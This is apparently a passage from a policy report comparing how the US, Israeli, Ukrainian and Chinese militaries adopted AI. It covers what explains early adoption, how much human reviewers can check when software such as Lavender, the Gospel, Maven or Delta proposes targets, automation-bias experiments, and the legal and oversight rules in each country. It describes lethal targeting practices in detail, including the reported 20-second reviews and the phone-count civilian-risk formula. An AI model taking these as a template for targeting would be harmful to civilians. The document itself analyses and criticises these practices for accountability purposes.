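For China, the theory predicts that the military will be early to adopt whatever Chinese companies already do well. Stokes expects the PLA to adopt predictive maintenance and logistics software relatively early for this reason. But Chinese companies are also very good at drones, so the theory would have fitted the 2020 contracts whether most were for drones or for logistics.

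An organization's flexibility is also hard to measure before it tries something new. Horowitz measured it by age in his study of terrorist groups, and critics in H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of diplomacy and security, argued that size would be better. Age doesn't help compare these programmes, because Maven's team, the JAIC, Israel's Targeting Directorate and Ukraine's volunteer groups were all new.

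### The organization that led the work

Two Pentagon offices, Maven and the JAIC, provide the best test of whether the lead organization affected where military AI began, because they had much else in common. They belonged to the same department and worked during the same war, and Jack Shanahan directed Maven and then the JAIC. Maven answered to the undersecretary for intelligence and began with drone video, while the JAIC had to serve all the armed services and began with helicopter engines and wildfires. This fits the idea that offices start with the problems of the people they answer to.

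The comparison between Maven and the JAIC isn't perfect. Maven was already working on drone video when the JAIC opened, so the JAIC had a reason to choose something else, and its managers wanted to start with easy projects. Robert Work may also have put Maven under the intelligence chief because he had already decided it would work on drone video.

Israel and Ukraine both had enemies next door, but in each country the first software was a better version of something the organization that built it already made. Unit 8200 kept a target bank for Israeli commanders and built software to fill it. Ukraine's Aerorozvidka group flew drones for frontline units and built a map of what the drones detected. An article in the IDF's own journal also suggests that intelligence was a centre of Israeli innovation, since two of the three innovative units it profiles belong to the Intelligence Directorate.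 However, the author chose which units to profile, and the article mentions similar work in the air force and elsewhere.

Israel and Ukraine also faced different enemies. Hamas hid in buildings and tunnels, so a carefully researched list of addresses stayed useful for months. Russian columns kept moving, so a list of their positions was out of date within hours. These differences might have led Ukraine to a live map even if an intelligence service had built it instead of volunteers, and Israel to a target bank even if volunteers had built it.

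In China, the Strategic Support Force appeared to control most of the PLA's resources for developing AI, according to Stokes. The Force handled space, cyber and electronic warfare, so if the lead organization decides what a military buys first, those fields should dominate the early purchases. Information and electronic warfare made up only a small share of the 2020 AI contracts. The Force awarded less than a fifth of those contracts, though, so it may have led research but not purchasing. *The PLA's Strategic Support Force and AI Innovation* (Nelson and Epstein, 2022) concluded that China's plans for integrating AI into the PLA remained opaque.

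### Military culture

In the 1970s and 1980s, precision-guided weapons, sensors and computer networks began to change how armies could fight, a shift strategists later called the revolution in military affairs. In *The Culture of Military Innovation*, Adamsky (2010) asks why three countries developed the theory and the weapons in different orders. Soviet officers worked out the theory before they had the weapons. The Americans built the weapons, then took about another decade to rethink warfare. Israel used the weapons in battle before the other two, but was the last to develop a theory.

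Adamsky attributes the different starting points to differences in how experts in each culture reason. In what he calls high-context cultures, people leave much unsaid and rely on shared background. They tend to think holistically, looking at how things relate, and new ideas usually start at the top. In low-context cultures, people spell things out and deal with the parts of a problem one at a time, and new ideas tend to come from below. Adamsky argues that holistic thinkers are better at noticing when several inventions together change the nature of war. His chapter *The US Revolution in Military Affairs* lists an "engineering approach to security" among the main American traits.

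Israel's starting point was a battle over the anti-aircraft missiles that Syria moved into Lebanon's Bekaa Valley in the summer of 1982. As Adamsky recounts in *The Israeli Revolution in Military Affairs*, Israel combined unmanned aircraft, airborne radar, jamming and guided missiles in a single attack. It destroyed 19 missile batteries in two hours and shot down more than 20 Syrian fighters in the next few hours, without losing a plane. The IDF kept the same doctrine and organization afterward, and its high command did not approve an institute to study such questions until 1994. Israeli officers had little interest in theory. A review in H-Diplo/ISSF reports that only 74 of the 3,057 articles in the IDF's professional journal between 1948 and 2000 dealt with it.

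If the same pattern held for AI, the United States would build tools before it had a new idea of war, and Israel would use AI in battle before anyone explained why. Adamsky's book doesn't cover China or Ukraine. But he describes Russian and "Eastern" thinking as moving from theory to particular cases, which suggests that China would theorize first, and perhaps Ukraine too, since its armed forces grew out of the Soviet ones.

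The United States fits this explanation fairly well, since Maven applied a commercial technique to an existing job. China seems to fit too. It has produced many articles on intelligentization, and there is little public evidence that it has AI in service, though secrecy would also leave little public evidence.

Israel reversed the pattern by creating the Targeting Directorate in 2019, the same year as Sariel's book and well before it first used the Gospel in combat. But the IDF still relied on striking targets from the air, as it had in 1982, and used the new technology to strike more of them.

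Ukraine's successful software came from volunteers rather than from the top, which is nearly the opposite of what its Soviet inheritance would suggest. The volunteers may have learned their habits in technology companies rather than in Soviet-style staff colleges, but then national culture is too broad a category to explain the difference. The historian Williamson Murray, quoted by the Australian Army Research Centre, emphasizes the culture that a particular military forms in peacetime. That doesn't explain Ukraine either, since the volunteer groups formed during the war.

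None of this refutes Adamsky, whose book covers how officers imagine future war but not how they later test or field anything. His later brief, *The Israeli Approach to Defense Innovation*, also considers structural and organizational factors. Horowitz points out another weakness of cultural explanations. It can be hard to tell whether an organization is open to a technology until it has tried to adopt it, and by then it is circular to explain the outcome by that openness.

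### What four cases cannot settle

Horowitz's theory probably best explains why the United States, Israel and Ukraine began with similar work, and which organization led the work probably best explains why they then diverged. Both judgements are uncertain because there are at least five explanations and only four countries, and the outcome for China is unknown. The other three countries shared several conditions that could each explain the common start, including commercial image recognition, a large volume of images and too few analysts. Telling which condition mattered would require a comparison with a country that lacked one of them.

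The four countries also influenced each other. A 2010 review on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money objected that the three countries in Adamsky's book were not independent observations, because each was part of one larger story about how the new doctrine developed. The same objection applies here, and some of the similarities may come from copying. Sariel wrote his book at an American military university, Ukraine received software from Palantir and tested Delta with NATO, and the PLA studies the war in Ukraine.

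Singapore would be a good country to add to the comparison. Like Israel, it is rich and short of people, but it has fought no recent war. UC Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation's *Military-Technological Innovation in Small States* already compares the two. If Singapore also began with intelligence analysis, a labour shortage would look like a better explanation than war. South Korea has a dangerous neighbour and strong technology companies but no active fighting. It developed a semi-autonomous sentry weapon, the SGR-A1, for its border with the North, so it may have begun with a weapon if that system used machine learning.

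Russia would be the most informative comparison. It is fighting the same war as Ukraine, but with a much larger and more centralized military and the tradition of theory that Adamsky describes. If Russian forces also first used AI to analyse drone video, the war or the technology would be the more likely cause. If they first used it for something else, organization and culture would explain more. To find out, researchers would need to know when Russian units began to rely on each system, but Russia is at least as secretive about that as China is.

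## How much can human reviewers check when AI proposes the targets?

Human reviewers can check a good deal when software proposes a few visibly military targets, such as tanks on a road, but very little when it proposes thousands of people based on their phone records. All four armed forces say that people make the decisions, but this leaves open how long those people have and what evidence they see.

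### What a reviewer has to establish

If software proposes a man in an apartment as a target, a reviewer has to establish who he is, whether he belongs to an armed group, whether he is there now, and how many civilians a strike would probably harm.

AI can be good at identifying people. In Gaza, Israeli soldiers used facial recognition to compare photographs of people in their homes with pictures in the Lavender database. One soldier told the Washington Post that the matches seemed accurate. But some soldiers worried that nobody had confirmed these people were still active members of Hamas, which facial recognition can't establish.

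Lavender's score estimates a person's military status from how closely they resemble known militants, but innocent people can share the same traits. According to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), the software sometimes flagged police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives and people who shared a militant's name and nickname. One intelligence officer asked whether someone who helps Hamas without drawing a salary counts as an operative. Collecting more data would not settle that question, because someone has to decide what counts as membership.

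A target's location is the information that goes out of date fastest. A program called "Where's Daddy?" tracked people on the target list and alerted an officer when one of them came home. +972 reports that on several occasions the bomb hit the house after the target had left, because officers hadn't checked again in real time.

The soldier described a simple formula that his unit used to estimate the risk to civilians in about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Analysts counted the phones connecting to a nearby cell tower and divided that by the number of people who normally lived in the district. If the result was 25 per cent or less, the software showed a green light, and a commander could decide whether to bomb. The formula missed children without phones and anyone whose battery had died. A single building's occupancy could also be very different from the district average. If a district has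 ten buildings of equal size, and nine are empty and one is full, its occupancy is 10 per cent, and the full building still gets a green light. The soldier thought phoning residents would have been more accurate but much slower.

### Minutes per target

The time available for each target follows from a short formula:

*minutes per target = reviewers × hours × 60 ÷ targets*

Ten reviewers working ten hours have 6,000 minutes between them. That is an hour each for 100 targets, but only three minutes each for 2,000. The table applies the same team to some of the daily totals from recent wars. The staffing is purely illustrative, since armed forces keep the real numbers secret, so the last two columns don't show how long anyone actually took. The Israeli total comes from air force announcements collected by the war crimes researcher Christopher Elliott, in *Expedient or Reckless?*

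| Targets a day | Where the total comes from | Minutes each, with ten reviewers | Reviewers needed for an hour each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Illustration | 60 | 10 |
| 340 | Average US strikes on Iran over 38 days | 18 | 34 |
| 860 | Israeli strikes in the first 100 hours of the 2023 war | 7 | 86 |
| 1,000 | US strikes on Iran in the first 24 hours | 6 | 100 |
| 2,000 | Targets that Delta is said to help destroy | 3 | 200 |
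| 5,000 | Estimate of what US staff can process with Maven and Claude | 1.2 | 500 |

If AI makes finding targets 50 times faster, a military needs 50 times as many reviewers to check each target as carefully as before. This would use up much of the labour the software saved.

An average also doesn't show how much review times vary between targets. A rocket launcher in a field may take a few minutes to check, and an apartment block several hours. According to the Post, Israeli analysts took from three minutes to five hours to vet a recommendation from the Gospel or Lavender.

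Elliott did a similar calculation for the IDF's lawyers. Tal Mimran, the former IDF legal adviser, had said there were at most 50, and Elliott guessed that perhaps ten were reviewing targets at any one time. Israel was striking about 36 targets an hour, so ten lawyers would have had about 17 minutes for each. Elliott found it hard to believe that they could make careful judgements at that pace. Seventeen minutes may be enough if an analyst has already prepared a good file, as was presumably true of many targets in the pre-war bank, but it is far too little if the lawyer has to go back to the raw intelligence.

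In a comment under the article, a former military lawyer named Cox objected that not every target file needs a lawyer. Cox, who had reviewed thousands of files, called legal review of each one a best practice when there was time. Well-trained commanders can make many of these decisions themselves. But Cox also said that a lawyer's concerns had several times prevented a strike that would have killed civilians. That is a good reason to expect more strikes that kill civilians when lawyers can't keep up.

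### Where the Lavender figures come from

Three figures dominate the debate about Lavender: 37,000 names, an error rate of about 10 per cent and 20 seconds of review. All three come from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call. Reports in other outlets add little evidence, because Fortune repeated the account but said it couldn't verify it, and Ynet apparently got the accuracy figure from the same officers.

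Four of the officers said Lavender had marked 37,000 people as suspected militants. This is not the number of people the IDF attacked. A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said the figure was a peak and that the total kept changing with the definition of a Hamas operative. At times the definition was broad enough to include police and civil defence workers.

The error rate comes from a check about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff manually investigated a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They concluded that Lavender was right in 90 per cent of cases, and the army then approved it for wide use. If the sample contained 300 people, sampling error alone means the true error rate could be anywhere between about 7 and 13 per cent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 mistakes among 37,000 names.

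The definition of a mistake is a bigger problem than chance. One source who had worked with Lavender's developers said that its training data included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he didn't consider militants. If the people who checked the sample used an equally loose definition of a militant, they would have counted some civilians as correctly identified.

The 90 per cent figure also applies only to the minimum score that the army required at the time. Sylvia (2025), in *The Israeli Military's Use of AI in Gaza*, notes that a low threshold can make a campaign effectively indiscriminate even if the software works well. B. said that when officers ran short of targets, they attacked people with lower scores. Those people looked less like known militants, so Lavender was probably wrong about them more often. Lowering the threshold also lengthened the list, which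 left reviewers less time to check each name.

The 20-second figure is B.'s estimate of how long he spent on each junior suspect, and he reviewed dozens a day. Hamas's military wing has no women, so he checked only that the target was a man, usually by listening to the voice. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

At that speed, one person could get through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The IDF's "target factory" had about 300 soldiers. If all of them had reviewed names for ten hours a day, they could have spent an hour on each name and finished in less than two weeks. Many of them had other work, but the comparison suggests that commanders' demand for speed mattered as much as a shortage of staff. B. said superiors shouted at his team to produce more targets.

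Sources in the Post's investigation said that the IDF had required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction and cut this to one when the war began. One person said that at certain times soldiers only had to confirm that the target was male. Another said that poorly trained soldiers sometimes attacked without confirming anything. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) concludes from the investigation that the reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong, but the investigation doesn't establish this. Review times probably varied a great deal between units, weeks and targets.

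It's also unclear how many strikes followed such brief checks. The +972 officers said the army approved wide use of Lavender two weeks into the war. But one of them said mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two before the army stopped, mainly to save bombs. If both are right, the two periods barely overlapped. However, another officer said tens of thousands of names went into the tracking programs weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza.

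### Why 10 per cent of names is not 10 per cent of strikes

The error rate for a list of names can differ from the rate of wrongful strikes because several steps, including human review, come between the list and a strike. Suppose Lavender flags 1,000 people and is wrong about 100. If careful reviewers catch 60 of the mistakes and reject nobody else, 40 of the remaining 940 names are wrong, or about 4 per cent. If they check only that each person is male, and ten of the 100 mistakes are women, 90 of the remaining 990 names are wrong, or about 9 per cent.

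The military then attacked only some of the people left on the list. The officers who spoke to +972 said that it attacked junior suspects at home, but avoided those in high-rise buildings because it didn't want to use expensive bombs on them. The share of mistakes may have been higher among the people attacked than on the list, because a civil defence worker with no reason to hide is easier to find at home than a militant who sleeps in a tunnel.

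A strike can also hit the wrong person when the target on the list does belong to Hamas. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened because a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or someone else. The sample tested whether the people on the list belonged to Hamas, so it probably missed most of these cases.

Civilians may be in more danger as bystanders than from being misidentified as targets. Two of the officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. In 1,000 strikes with a 10 per cent error rate, 100 of the intended targets would be the wrong people. If each strike also killed one bystander on average, bystanders would outnumber them by ten to one. At 15 bystanders per strike, they would outnumber them by 150 to one. Even if reviewers identified every target correctly, most of these deaths would still occur.

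### The IDF's reply and attempts to reconcile the accounts

The IDF rejected much of this in a reply to the *Guardian*. As in its public statement, it described Lavender as only a database and said analysts must check each target independently. It also said it assesses the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each strike separately, which contradicts the officers' account of a fixed allowance. It denied having any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

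The reply mostly describes what the IDF's directives require and gives no error rate or review time. Mimran and another Israeli academic, Gal Dahan, defend the process in more detail. They say software contributes only at a very early stage, and that lawyers and more senior intelligence officers then examine its recommendations in a "target room". Mimran says these reviewers sometimes reject a target.

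Elliott thinks both accounts can be largely true. The IDF and its defenders describe what the tools were for and how the procedure should work, while the intelligence officers describe what happened in the first weeks of a war that began with a shock. Under that pressure, analysts treated the list as final when it should have been a starting point for their work. Both sides agree that a person approved each target, and Elliott notes that the IDF never explicitly denied the reported 20-second reviews.

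This is probably the best available explanation, but it assumes that the anonymous officers were telling the truth, which the IDF disputes. Cox criticized Elliott for relying on them. Elliott also argues that the tools sped up Israel's collective revenge. Some of the officers did speak of revenge, but the number of strikes is poor evidence of motive.

Elliott and Cox also disagree about Fire Factory, the strike-planning program. Mimran and Dahan describe it as combining two stages, developing a target and choosing a weapon. Elliott wants different people to handle these stages, so that those who carry out attacks don't also decide whom to attack. Cox replies that intelligence and operations staff work side by side for good reason, and that separating them would put civilians at greater risk. Either way, a program that joins the two stages removes a point at which someone might have checked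 the target again.

A reviewer who sees one file at a time may approve every target correctly and never consider whether the army should be destroying so much in total. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, argues that armies used to leave many lawful targets alone, partly because they couldn't find or attack them all. If software finds 50 targets a day where people found 100 a year, that limit largely disappears. Shereshevsky presents this argument as theory and leaves open whether an army without such software would have been any less destructive.

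### Review in Maven and Delta

Maven's users usually start with something they can see, such as a vehicle in a satellite image. According to an article from the US Army War College, people can, at least in principle, verify a machine's identification of a vehicle, and can retrain a model that gets it wrong.

Recognizing a vehicle doesn't establish who is in it, which is harder to judge. In the 2019 raid on Barisha, Maven's software correctly detected a vehicle, but people misjudged who was in it, and the attack killed two farm workers.

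Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, as saying during the war with Iran that humans would always decide what to shoot and when. But when 20 people matched the output of a targeting cell of 2,000, the staff time for each target fell by about 99 per cent. Whether that weakened human scrutiny depends on which work disappeared. Some of the time was saved because staff no longer had to move detections between systems by hand, which didn't reduce scrutiny. But some of the 2,000 were presumably examining intelligence, and public accounts don't show how much of that work was also cut.

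Adding Claude makes checking harder. The War College article distinguishes software that recognizes vehicles from generative AI that helps analyse intelligence or plan operations. A user can check the recognition software by comparing the box on the screen with the picture underneath it. Checking a summary of 200 reports would mean reading the reports, so the summary would save no time.

Delta has some advantages for reviewers, who can question the person who reported a target and watch the drone's video. The drone pilot also often sees the target until impact. The work is spread across many units. If Ukraine's 2,000 targets a day were divided evenly among the nearly 700 units with their own procurement budgets, each would have about three a day.

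These advantages would be much weaker in a city than on the front line, where most targets are military vehicles and positions and few civilians remain. A crew that has spent all morning looking for a tank may also be too quick to identify something as one. As Avengers does more of the searching and drones fly more of the final approach themselves, it becomes more important for the pilot to check the target, but also easier to skip that check. Neither the Pentagon nor Ukraine seems to have published how often reviewers reject targets that AI proposes.

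### Do soldiers trust AI advice too much?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Both can lead to deaths, and Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew rejected the Aegis system's correct identification of a civilian aircraft.

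They tested both tendencies on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from what they believed was either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in training. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022.

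In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer for themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and members of the public did so in 9.0 per cent. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right. After adjusting for differences such as age and skill, the researchers estimated that when the AI's advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent.

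Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that aversion is much more common than over-trust, but the 45 per cent figure looks unreliable. They say they analysed cases in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer, yet the 516 cadet trials are almost exactly the number one would expect if they had included all the easier rounds with AI advice. A cadet who answered correctly, got the same answer from the AI and kept it may therefore count as having rejected the AI's advice. The figures on wrong advice are more reliable, because people had to change their answer to count as misled.

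Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer if they believed the source had been extensively tested. This is sensible if the source really was tested, but the finding also suggests how a figure like Lavender's 90 per cent could discourage officers from checking.

A second set of experiments used people closer to the real job. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a targeting system and tested how 2,015 Israeli military personnel responded to it. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of civilian harm. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers.

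This difference shrank when people saw more detail about the evidence behind a recommendation, and Shereshevsky says it disappeared. The abstract describes this as more thoughtful evaluation. But being more willing to approve AI-proposed strikes is an improvement only if the proposals are good, and it isn't clear from the published summaries whether the added detail helped people spot bad ones.

Studies of other kinds of work have found mixed evidence of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task, while all four of the others used experts on realistic work. The Australian Army Research Centre describes simulated decisions about lethal force in which people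 may have given the AI's information no weight.

Experiments so far give little support to the common fear that soldiers will naturally defer to a machine. But they don't refute the reports from Gaza, because the officers who spoke to +972 said the army told them to treat Lavender's output much like an order, which is different from automation bias. An officer who privately distrusts the software will still approve its targets if the rules require only a check that the target is male. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that bad procedures can cause harm even if individual operators aren't biased.

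The experiments also differ from war in ways that probably make review look easier. The cadets could see the right answer in the picture, as a Maven user sometimes can, but nobody can see from a score whether a person belongs to Hamas. The West Point test also covered only bad advice that people received, not information the software failed to show them. War on the Rocks (2026) warns that when an institution rewards speed, AI can narrow a commander's options before the commander knows there was a choice. A reviewer can reject a proposed target, but can't easily notice if the software omitted a report that would have ruled it out.

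### Review by officers the PLA does not trust

Probasco and colleagues say that the PLA wants decision-support systems partly to make up for perceived weaknesses in its officers. They take this point from an earlier essay by Bresnick, a member of their team, rather than from the procurement requests they collected, so the requests are consistent with it but don't prove it.

Other evidence suggests that the PLA doubts its officers. Blasko told a US congressional commission that the PLA criticizes itself in slogans such as the "Five Incapables". Since 2006, official assessments have questioned whether the PLA can win a modern war, and later ones doubt whether "some" leaders can command in combat. FPRI (2025), an American think tank, adds that the PLA uses AI-supported war games and planning as a substitute for combat experience. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that this and Xi Jinping's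 purges of senior commanders are both signs that Xi doesn't fully trust the army's competence.

If this is right, the PLA would be relying on officers to catch the mistakes of software it bought because it doubted those officers. Officers who have never fought have less experience to draw on when judging a confident recommendation. Rejecting it may also put their careers at risk, because they would be responsible for a bad result, whereas if they followed it they could blame the software. That gives them a strong reason to agree during a purge. A weak officer may still make better decisions with good software than without it, but no public experiment has tested this with PLA officers.

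The PLA's official position is that commanders remain responsible. The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025) reports that the PLA prefers a model in which "humans plan and AI executes". Taken literally, this means that people exercise most of their judgement before the software starts work, when the commander sets the goal, and less when the software proposes a particular ship or building as a target.

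Political pressure could also distort the data that the PLA's AI depends on, according to an argument described in a summary published by the Royal Australian Air Force. If units try to please their superiors by exaggerating their readiness, the software will plan with forces that aren't ready, and a reviewer who sees the same reports will have no way to tell.

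## Which rules and outside bodies constrain military AI in each country?

The AI that these four armed forces use most is software that helps people choose targets, and very few binding rules cover it. The officers who review those targets belong to the organization that wants the strikes, so it matters a great deal whether anyone outside it can check the software. The general laws of war applied to AI from the start, but rules written for AI came later or still haven't appeared in public.

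| Country | First known operational use | First public AI rules that covered it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | December 2017, Maven's drone-video software | February 2020, five ethical principles |
| Israel | 2019, the Targets Center; 2021, the Gospel in combat | None; the IDF described its internal directives in 2024 |
| Ukraine | 2024, Avengers | None; the defence ministry was drafting data rules in 2026 |
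| China | Unknown; the oldest known contracts are from 2020 | None; diplomats published a position paper in 2021 |

The United States wrote rules for autonomous weapons in 2012, five years before Maven and before it had built most of the weapons they covered. The rules didn't apply to Maven because a person still chose what to attack, so the AI that the Pentagon fielded went about 26 months without rules of its own.

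### The duty to review new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states to review any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" they develop or acquire. They must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Ukraine and China are parties to the protocol. The United States signed but never ratified it, and Israel never signed. The Pentagon has reviewed its weapons since 1974 under its own policy, and Israel has told other governments that it reviews new weapons too.

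A lawyer doing such a review first checks whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as one bans blinding lasers. The lawyer then asks whether the weapon would cause needless suffering and whether soldiers can aim it at a military target and limit its effects. Each state reviews its own weapons and doesn't have to publish the results.

Decision-support software may fall outside this duty. Suppose an air force buys a program that searches photographs and phone records and recommends buildings to bomb. The bombs and aircraft passed their reviews decades ago. The program can't hurt anyone by itself, and an officer approves every target. On a narrow reading of the duty, the program isn't a weapon, so the air force doesn't have to review it.

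The International Committee of the Red Cross reads Article 36 more broadly, to also cover how armed forces use their weapons. That reading seems better for software that changes how a force fights. The Gospel, for example, seems to have changed Israel's method of warfare by speeding up its search for targets, even though the bombs stayed the same.

The narrow reading also treats the same software differently depending on where it runs. When Avengers marks a tank on the Delta map, it probably needs no weapons review. If engineers install the same recognition model on a drone that then steers itself into the tank, the model becomes part of a weapon.

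Even a thorough legal review can miss later changes to a weapon's software, because lawyers usually review a weapon before it enters service and the software keeps changing afterwards. A lawyer who had approved Lavender at its original threshold, for example, would in effect have approved a different system from the one officers reportedly used when they ran short of targets.

### The American directive and the 2026 changes

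Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons in November 2012. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the directive requires the department, among other things, to test a weapon's hardware and software, teach operators what its autonomy can and can't do in realistic conditions, and give them controls they can readily understand. The revised directive, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), applies to every part of the department and every stage from design to use.

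Senior officials must also review weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, once before development and again before deployment, as the Department of Defense explained when it revised the directive. Exemptions include some systems that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles.

It isn't clear how often officials have done this review. Around the time of the 2023 revision, Breaking Defense cited a Pentagon statement suggesting that no weapon had been through the review. Either nobody had proposed a weapon autonomous and lethal enough to need one, or officials had waived it, which the deputy secretary can mostly do "in cases of urgent military need". Later statements were more ambiguous about whether any weapon had been reviewed.

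Maven remains outside the directive as long as a person selects the target. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to close this gap by treating the whole kill chain, from sensor to strike, as a weapon system. The directive would then cover software such as Maven, but it could also cover radios and mapping tools, so the department would need a way to decide which components to include.

The ethical principles of 2020 are broader and apply to all the department's AI, whether it is used in combat or in an office. They require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Traceable" means that staff understand how a system works and can audit it, and "governable" means that they can notice unintended behaviour and switch the system off. The principles set no maximum error rate and give no outside body a right to carry out inspections.

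In his January 2026 AI strategy memo, Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract the department signs for AI services. The order appears in the memo's section on responsible AI, which promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism". Under the clause, only the law and the department's own policies limit how it uses the AI. No American statute bans autonomous weapons, so most of the limits on them are policies the department can rewrite.

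On 5 June a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The memorandum aims to "responsibly accelerate" AI in intelligence and warfighting, as quoted in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. A yearly review makes sense because the technology changes fast and more than ten years passed between the original directive and the 2023 revision. It also gives officials a regular opportunity to loosen the rules.

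The rules also need people to apply them. American law requires weapons to undergo field tests under realistic combat conditions. In May 2025 the Pentagon ordered its testing office to cut nearly 74 per cent of its staff and 80 per cent of its budget, according to Steckler. The order left the legal requirement in place, but two former directors of the office warned that the cuts could leave troops with new tools "that fail when it matters most".

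### What Congress can see and change

Congress has more power over military AI than any other legislature in this comparison because it controls the money. Its defence committees receive the budget request, including the classified parts, and can refuse to fund a programme. But the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that the Pentagon itself struggled to say what its AI projects were for, and committees can't easily question AI spending that has no line of its own in the budget.

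Recent defence laws require the Pentagon to tell the congressional defence committees within 30 days when it changes Directive 3000.09, and to report each year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Neither requirement covers a targeting system like Maven as long as a person selects the targets.

Individual members of Congress can ask for more information. A week after the June memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a hasty rewrite (Gallego (2026)). He asked how the Pentagon would protect American and allied troops if the revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. The department decides how much to disclose in reply to such letters.

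A statute would be a stronger check, since Hegseth can rewrite a directive but not a law. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, Coons and Reed (2026) proposed writing the review and verification of autonomous weapons and AI into law. Their bill also sets a policy on "maximizing" autonomy and AI, so its sponsors also want the military to adopt the technology quickly. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported progress in July. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to include such protections in the fiscal year 2027 defence bill.

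American courts have done much less to constrain the military. Judges usually decline to review strikes abroad, which they regard as a matter for the president and Congress. After the Barisha attack, the US military itself ruled on the wounded farm worker's claim.

### Israeli lawyers, judges and auditors

Military lawyers are the closest check on Israeli targeting. They belong to the Military Advocate General's Corps, which takes its legal guidance from the civilian attorney general rather than the chief of staff, so they have some independence from the commanders they advise. That independence doesn't give them more time to review targets, and it helps little if the file they review omits how the software reached its recommendation.

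Israel's Supreme Court has been more willing than American courts to hear cases about military operations. In 2006 it ruled on Israel's policy of killing members of armed groups whom the state accused of terrorism. The judges set conditions for these attacks rather than banning or approving the policy as a whole. They required the army to have well-founded information about each person, to prefer arrest where feasible, and to keep harm to bystanders proportionate. They also required an independent investigation after each attack.

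Those conditions are well suited to judging AI-proposed targets. An officer who checks only that a target is male would struggle to meet the first. But a petitioner would need evidence of how the army chose a particular target, and the army keeps that secret. No Israeli court seems to have ruled on the Gospel or Lavender.

Israel's state comptroller, who audits the government on behalf of the Knesset (parliament), can also examine the IDF. Much of this work is not public, because the Knesset can keep parts of a report secret on security grounds. A 2024 audit criticized Israel's lack of a long-term national plan for AI, but it concerned the country's standing in the technology, not how the IDF finds targets. Knesset members who oversee intelligence also meet in closed session.

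Dolinko and Antebi found that, as of May 2023, no single Israeli body was responsible for overseeing defence AI. They wanted a national plan with its own budget and oversight. Their main worry was that Israel would lose its lead to better-organized competitors, not that the IDF would attack the wrong people. Israel has since set up or enlarged other bodies, including the IDF's AI division and its new branch for autonomous warfare. These bodies develop and use AI, so although they may help coordinate scattered projects, they aren't independent of the people who want the results.

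The United States, Israel's main ally, has occasionally used its influence over Israel. In May 2024 it held back a shipment of 2,000-pound bombs because of Israel's plans to attack the city of Rafah. The hold restricted one of the weapons Israel might use there but not the software that proposed targets.

### Ukraine's fast approvals

Ukraine had no rules on military AI before the 2022 invasion, and Bondar reported in 2024 that the government didn't plan to introduce any. The digital ministry offered companies voluntary guidelines to prepare them for later regulation of civilian AI. Bondar says this permissive approach is one reason Ukraine developed military AI quickly, since engineers could send a prototype to the front without waiting for a regulator to approve it.

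The defence ministry still has to approve equipment before units can formally adopt it. Approval for unmanned systems used to take one to two years, but Steckler reports that Ukraine has cut this to as little as two weeks. A Ukrainian soldier saw little danger in the faster approach, saying, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it."

That works well for a cheap drone that won't fly straight, because the crew sees the problem at once, but less well for recognition software. If Avengers mistakes a tractor for an armoured vehicle, the crew that hits it may never find out, and the ministry may go on believing that the software works.

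Ukraine's parliament has kept working under martial law. It must approve each extension, usually every 90 days, and it appoints and dismisses defence ministers. But Ukraine can't hold a parliamentary election until martial law ends, and a legislature at war has little reason to delay software that soldiers say helps them. Targeting details are secret because Russia would read anything published.

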